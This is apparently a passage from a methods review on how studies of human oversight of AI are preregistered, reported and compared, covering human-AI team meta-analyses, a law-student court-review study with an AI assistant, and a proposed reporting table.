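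Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. In 2024, Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but they did not have smaller effects or fewer positive results. One reason may be that a plan only constrains researchers if someone compares it with the paper. Aline Claesen and colleagues made that comparison in 2021 for 27 early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none.

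By that standard, Recchia and colleagues' appendix on deviations is unusually open. These comparisons all come from psychology. They are also observational, so careful researchers may be more likely to preregister. The comparisons support Registered Reports more strongly than preregistration alone.

### Weak theories and poor measures

Aba Szollosi and colleagues have objected that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. If a theory is so vague that it permits many predictions, writing one down in advance does not improve the theory, and confirming that prediction is only weak evidence about the theory. A strong theory would already determine which result to expect and how to measure it.

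The objection applies to oversight research. "Debate helps people judge AI answers" does not specify which people, which questions or what debate has to outperform, so a team could preregister almost any version of it. Preregistration also would not have fixed the questions in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the true claim was always the optimistic one.

Defenders of preregistration mostly accept this but consider it a separate problem. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that a plan lets other people judge how easily a prediction could have failed, which they can't do if the researchers may have adjusted the analysis afterwards. Brian Nosek and colleagues add that writing a plan is hard partly because it exposes vague ideas. For example, a team that must name its primary baseline will notice if it hasn't decided what debate is supposed to outperform.

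Han and Kim tested whether rewriting unclear parts of a scoring guide would improve a panel of AI judges. On one of three datasets, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, more than the minimum of 0.05 they had set in advance. On another, it rose by only 0.027. The 95% interval for that gain excluded zero, so without the minimum they might have counted it as a second success. The plan also listed agreement with human raters as a primary outcome, which did not detectably improve on any dataset. If they had registered only agreement among the judges, they could have followed the plan exactly and still reported that the judges had improved. They included the human ratings because earlier research had shown that AI judges can agree with one another and still disagree with people.

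Registered Reports partly address the objection, because reviewers see the measures and baselines while the team can still change them. A reviewer at that stage could have asked Yan for a margin, or asked Carro and colleagues for questions where the claimed achievement never happened.

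## Reporting results so that studies can be compared

Researchers can follow a registered plan exactly and still leave out numbers that others need to compare their study with other studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) faced this problem in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. To qualify, a study had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. It also had to give the number of participants in each condition and the standard deviation of their scores, or enough information to calculate it.

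The researchers screened 5,126 papers and kept 74. They filled in some missing values by calculating them from confidence intervals, downloading public data or measuring points on charts. For others, they wrote to the papers' authors and dropped the results if they got no reply.

### The better of human and AI

The experiments used different tasks and scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference to Hedges' *g*, which measures differences in standard deviations, like Cohen's *d*, but corrects for small samples. They compared each human-AI team with people alone, and also with either people or the AI, whichever had the higher average score:

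| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people outscored the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI outscored people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

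In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Most oversight experiments are decision tasks with a model that outscores the judges. Human-AI teams did badly on decision tasks, and also on tasks where the model outscored people working alone.

One of the reviewed papers, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows how people's own ability affects their results with an AI. It used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding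 when to trust the AI.

Comparing teams with whichever scored higher, people alone or the AI alone, is slightly biased against teams because the choice is made after the scores are known. Suppose people and the AI are equally accurate, and each average has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the higher score will be 1.7 points above their true accuracy, so a team that is as good as either will appear 1.7 points worse. The bias is negligible when one side is far ahead. The analysis also weighted studies by the variation between participants and did not account for the number of items, although one study used 500 images and another only 15.

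The average also doesn't show changes over time. Recchia and colleagues note that the review found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

### An update with few AI-only scores

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. This time, studies qualified even if they had not tested the AI alone. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

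Only 54 of the 451 experiments reported the AI's own score. For the other 88%, readers can tell whether AI helped people but not whether the AI would have done better alone. The 54 may also differ from the rest, so the average shortfall may not apply to the experiments that didn't report this score.

The automation also adds some uncertainty. A second AI model checked 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 83% of the full-text inclusion decisions. In the 30 papers it checked for data extraction, it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

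Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 review is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. Human–AI teams in those conditions scored slightly above the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.12), and teams in the other conditions scored below it (*g* = −0.17), though the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was stronger where the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

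None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain this pattern. Reports should still state whether judges received feedback, because people overseeing a model on unsolved problems would get none.

### Law students reviewing court cases

A court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff, when the defendant never responds. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 66 law students reviewed requests for such judgments from companies that had bought people's unpaid debts. The researchers worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where staff spend about four minutes on each case.

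Every student had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 randomly assigned cases, with up to ten minutes for each. They decided whether each case met each of seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. Students in one arm worked alone, while those in the other saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with an explanation and links to the relevant passages in the files. Trained research assistants had supplied the answer key by majority vote, with three judging each case.

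The paper reports that students with the AI were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The 6.0% is a relative gain. Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points (p = .0001), which is a 46% reduction in errors. Because the same accuracy result can be reported as 6.0%, 5.3 points or 46%, readers need the accuracy scores with and without the AI to compare it with other studies.

The published results for the seven requirements allow a fuller comparison. There were 204 reviews in each arm, which makes 1,428 decisions, and in 89 of these the case failed the requirement:

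| | Accuracy | Defects caught, of 89 | Valid requirements rejected, of 1,339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 88.4% | 67 | about 143 |
| AI alone | 92.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Students with the AI | 93.7% | 75 | about 76 |
| Marking everything satisfied | 93.8% | 0 | 0 |

By the standard of the 2024 review, this is a good result, because the team scored 1 point above the AI, the better of the two. Worledge and colleagues note that they did not show this advantage to be statistically significant. But a person who marked every requirement as satisfied without opening a file would have matched the team and beaten both the students alone and the AI alone. Researchers who compare a team only with the better of human and AI can therefore miss a null baseline that beats both.

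That null baseline is close to what the court had been doing. In a random sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none for failing the requirements studied, although the researchers found six that it should have rejected outright.

However, marking every requirement as satisfied catches no defects, while the team caught 75 and needlessly rejected about 76 valid requirements. If missing a defect is even slightly worse than rejecting a valid requirement, the team's work is better than blanket approval. Students working alone caught 67 defects and needlessly rejected about 143 valid requirements, so a missed defect would have to be at least 2.1 times as bad as a needless rejection for their work to be better than blanket approval.

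The AI's clearest benefit was therefore that it nearly halved needless rejections. The evidence that it helped students find defects is weaker, because six of the eight additional catches came from a single requirement, which involves comparing the amount requested with the original complaint.

### When unfinished means satisfied

After ten minutes, the website closed the case and marked any undecided requirement as satisfied. Since 94% of the requirements were in fact satisfied, this rule was right more often than the unaided students.

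The rule probably affected the unaided students more, since they are more likely to have run out of time. Based on the published time savings, they spent nearly six minutes on an average case, while students with the AI spent just over four. The paper does not report how many requirements either group left unfinished.

Suppose the unaided students left 10% of requirements unfinished and the assisted students left none. The rule would then have had opposite effects on two outcomes:

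| | Students alone, as published | Students alone, finished decisions only | Students with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.4% | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Share of defects caught | 75% | 84% | 84% |

The rule would have made the AI's benefit for accuracy look slightly smaller, but produced all of its apparent benefit for catching defects. The students would have missed the extra defects because they never reached them. Missing them is still a failing in a court with little time, but the remedy might be a longer time limit instead of an AI assistant.

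The time limit also cuts off the slowest reviews, so the true time savings may be larger than 25.9%. To let readers judge these effects, researchers should report the number of unfinished answers in each arm and repeat the main analysis without them. They should also avoid a default that is usually right, or at least report how often it is right.

### Existing reporting forms

Several tools already help researchers report studies with human judges. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form for experiments in which people rate the output of language systems. The form has sections on the paper, the system, the sample and participants, the qualities people rated, and ethics. Researchers report how many items they used, how they selected them and what statistical power the sample gives, with a link to the calculation. They also report who the evaluators were,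 how they recruited them and what training the evaluators had. Researchers can complete the form before a study as part of a preregistration.

Most of this applies directly to oversight studies, but the five questions about the system cover only its input and output types, task and languages. Someone could answer all five without stating which version of the model the judges saw or how often the model was right.

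In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues published a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, the scores used to compare people with AI models on the same test. They used it to review 115 baselines. The checklist suits the unaided arm of an oversight study well because that arm is a human baseline. An oversight study also has to describe what happens when judges see the model's answer, which a comparison between people and models does not involve.

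The ReproHum project shows how much information papers leave out without such forms. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) wanted several laboratories to repeat earlier human evaluations of language systems. Of the 116 suitable papers they found from two leading publication venues, fewer than 5% contained enough public information to repeat the experiment. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of participant in 37.

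The team wrote to authors from all 116 papers, and 39% replied. Only 20 papers had authors who could supply enough information for the next stage. The most common reason for missing information was that the author had left a position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Even after further questions, the team could not establish all the details it needed for 8 of the 28 experiments in those 20 papers.

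Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments and found errors or design flaws in five of them. They gave up the original plan and decided to correct and standardise experiments first, then run each corrected version twice. Their findings show that asking authors for details later is a poor substitute for publishing them, but not that the original results were wrong, because the team changed the plan before comparing any repetitions with the originals.

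The general forms leave out four things that researchers need to report in oversight studies: the model's accuracy on the items judges saw, the scores of null baselines, judges' accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong, and how undecided or unfinished answers were treated.

### A one-page reporting table

The table below adds these to the basic facts about a study, with the court study as an example. "Calculated" marks figures that a reader can work out from the paper although it does not state them:

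| What to report | Court study | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-4.1, with tools that read the files and find relevant pages | Dated version and full prompts |
| Model's accuracy on the exact items | 87% to 98% by requirement; 92.7% on average (calculated) | – |
| Deference | 92.7% (calculated) | – |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 93.8% (calculated) | – |
| Majority answer of unaided judges | – | Score |
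| Model self-consistency | – | Score |
| Judges' accuracy when the model was right | 93% to 97% (calculated) | Exact figure |
| Judges' accuracy when the model was wrong | Over 50% | Exact figure |
| People per arm | 66 in total | Number in each arm |
| Items per arm | 204 reviews of seven requirements, from a pool of 168 cases | Number of different cases in each arm |
| Main difference, with interval | 5.3 points; about 3 to 8 (calculated) | An interval that allows for several reviews by one person |
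| Exclusions | 12 of the 200 original cases | Whether the researchers excluded any people or reviews |
| Undecided or unfinished answers | Counted as satisfied | Number in each arm |
| Pay and time | $100 gift card and dinner for four hours; up to ten minutes per case | – |
| Feedback during the task | None mentioned | Clear statement |
| Registered plan and deviations | None mentioned | Clear statement |
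| Public judgment-level data | None mentioned | Every decision, with the AI's recommendation |

The most puzzling gap is how many students the results include. If 66 students reviewed 12 cases each, there should be 792 reviews, but the results cover 408. Seventeen students per arm would produce 204 reviews per arm, or 408 in total, leaving 32 students unaccounted for. The researchers may have kept only reviews they could pair across the two arms. They may also have tested another version of the assistant, since one table refers to the "citation-assisted" team, although the paper describes only two conditions.

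Either explanation could be innocent, but it affects how strong a conclusion the results can support. The calculation of the 3 to 8 point interval assumes that the 204 pairs of reviews are independent, so the interval is probably too narrow if the pairs come from only 34 people.

The missing numbers would also make the study harder to include in a meta-analysis. Unlike most studies, it reports scores for people, the AI and the team, but it omits the number of participants per condition and the standard deviations, which Vaccaro and colleagues required. They would have had to work these out from the p-values or ask the authors for them.

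In this case, the published totals give only a range for judges' accuracy when the model was right. The AI made about 104 errors in 1,428 recommendations, and students corrected most of them, according to the paper. The team made about 1,338 right decisions. If students corrected just over half of the errors, they must have kept about 97% of the AI's right answers, and if they corrected all of them, about 93%. Calculating the exact figure would require the individual decisions.

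### Calculating a baseline the authors left out

Judgment-level data has one row per decision, or an equivalent layout, instead of only totals and averages. Later readers can use it to calculate baselines that the original researchers did not think of.

Suppose a paper tests a protocol in which three judges discuss each question with an AI adviser and agree on an answer. The groups are right on 80% of the questions, compared with an average of 60% for judges working alone. The paper concludes that the discussions add 20 points. It has no other baseline, but the researchers have published the model's answers and every answer from the unaided arm, which for simplicity has only five questions:

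| Question | Right answer | Model | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | B | B | A | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | A | A |

The judges gave 9 right answers out of 15, which is the published 60%. Their majority answer was right on four of the five questions, or 80%, so three people voting without speaking to each other or to the AI would have matched the discussion groups. Accepting the model's answer would also have scored 80%.

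A reader with only the published averages could have worked out only that the majority vote scored between 40% and 80%, and would not have known the model's score.

Such reanalysis has already changed how researchers read one oversight study, the 2022 chatbot experiment by Bowman's team. Recchia and colleagues could question its results only because the team had shared its transcripts. Berger and colleagues used data on individual trials to examine how people's use of AI changed during an experiment, but they did this for just three studies, and they complain that few such datasets are public.

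A useful file for an oversight study would list a code for the judge, the question, the arm and the right answer for each decision. It would also record the answer and arguments the judge saw, the judge's answer and confidence before and after the protocol, the time taken, and whether the judge finished. Researchers should include the people they excluded and explain why, so that readers can repeat the analysis with them. For the court study, this file would let readers work out how many people were in each arm, how many requirements were unfinished and what share of the AI's errors students corrected.
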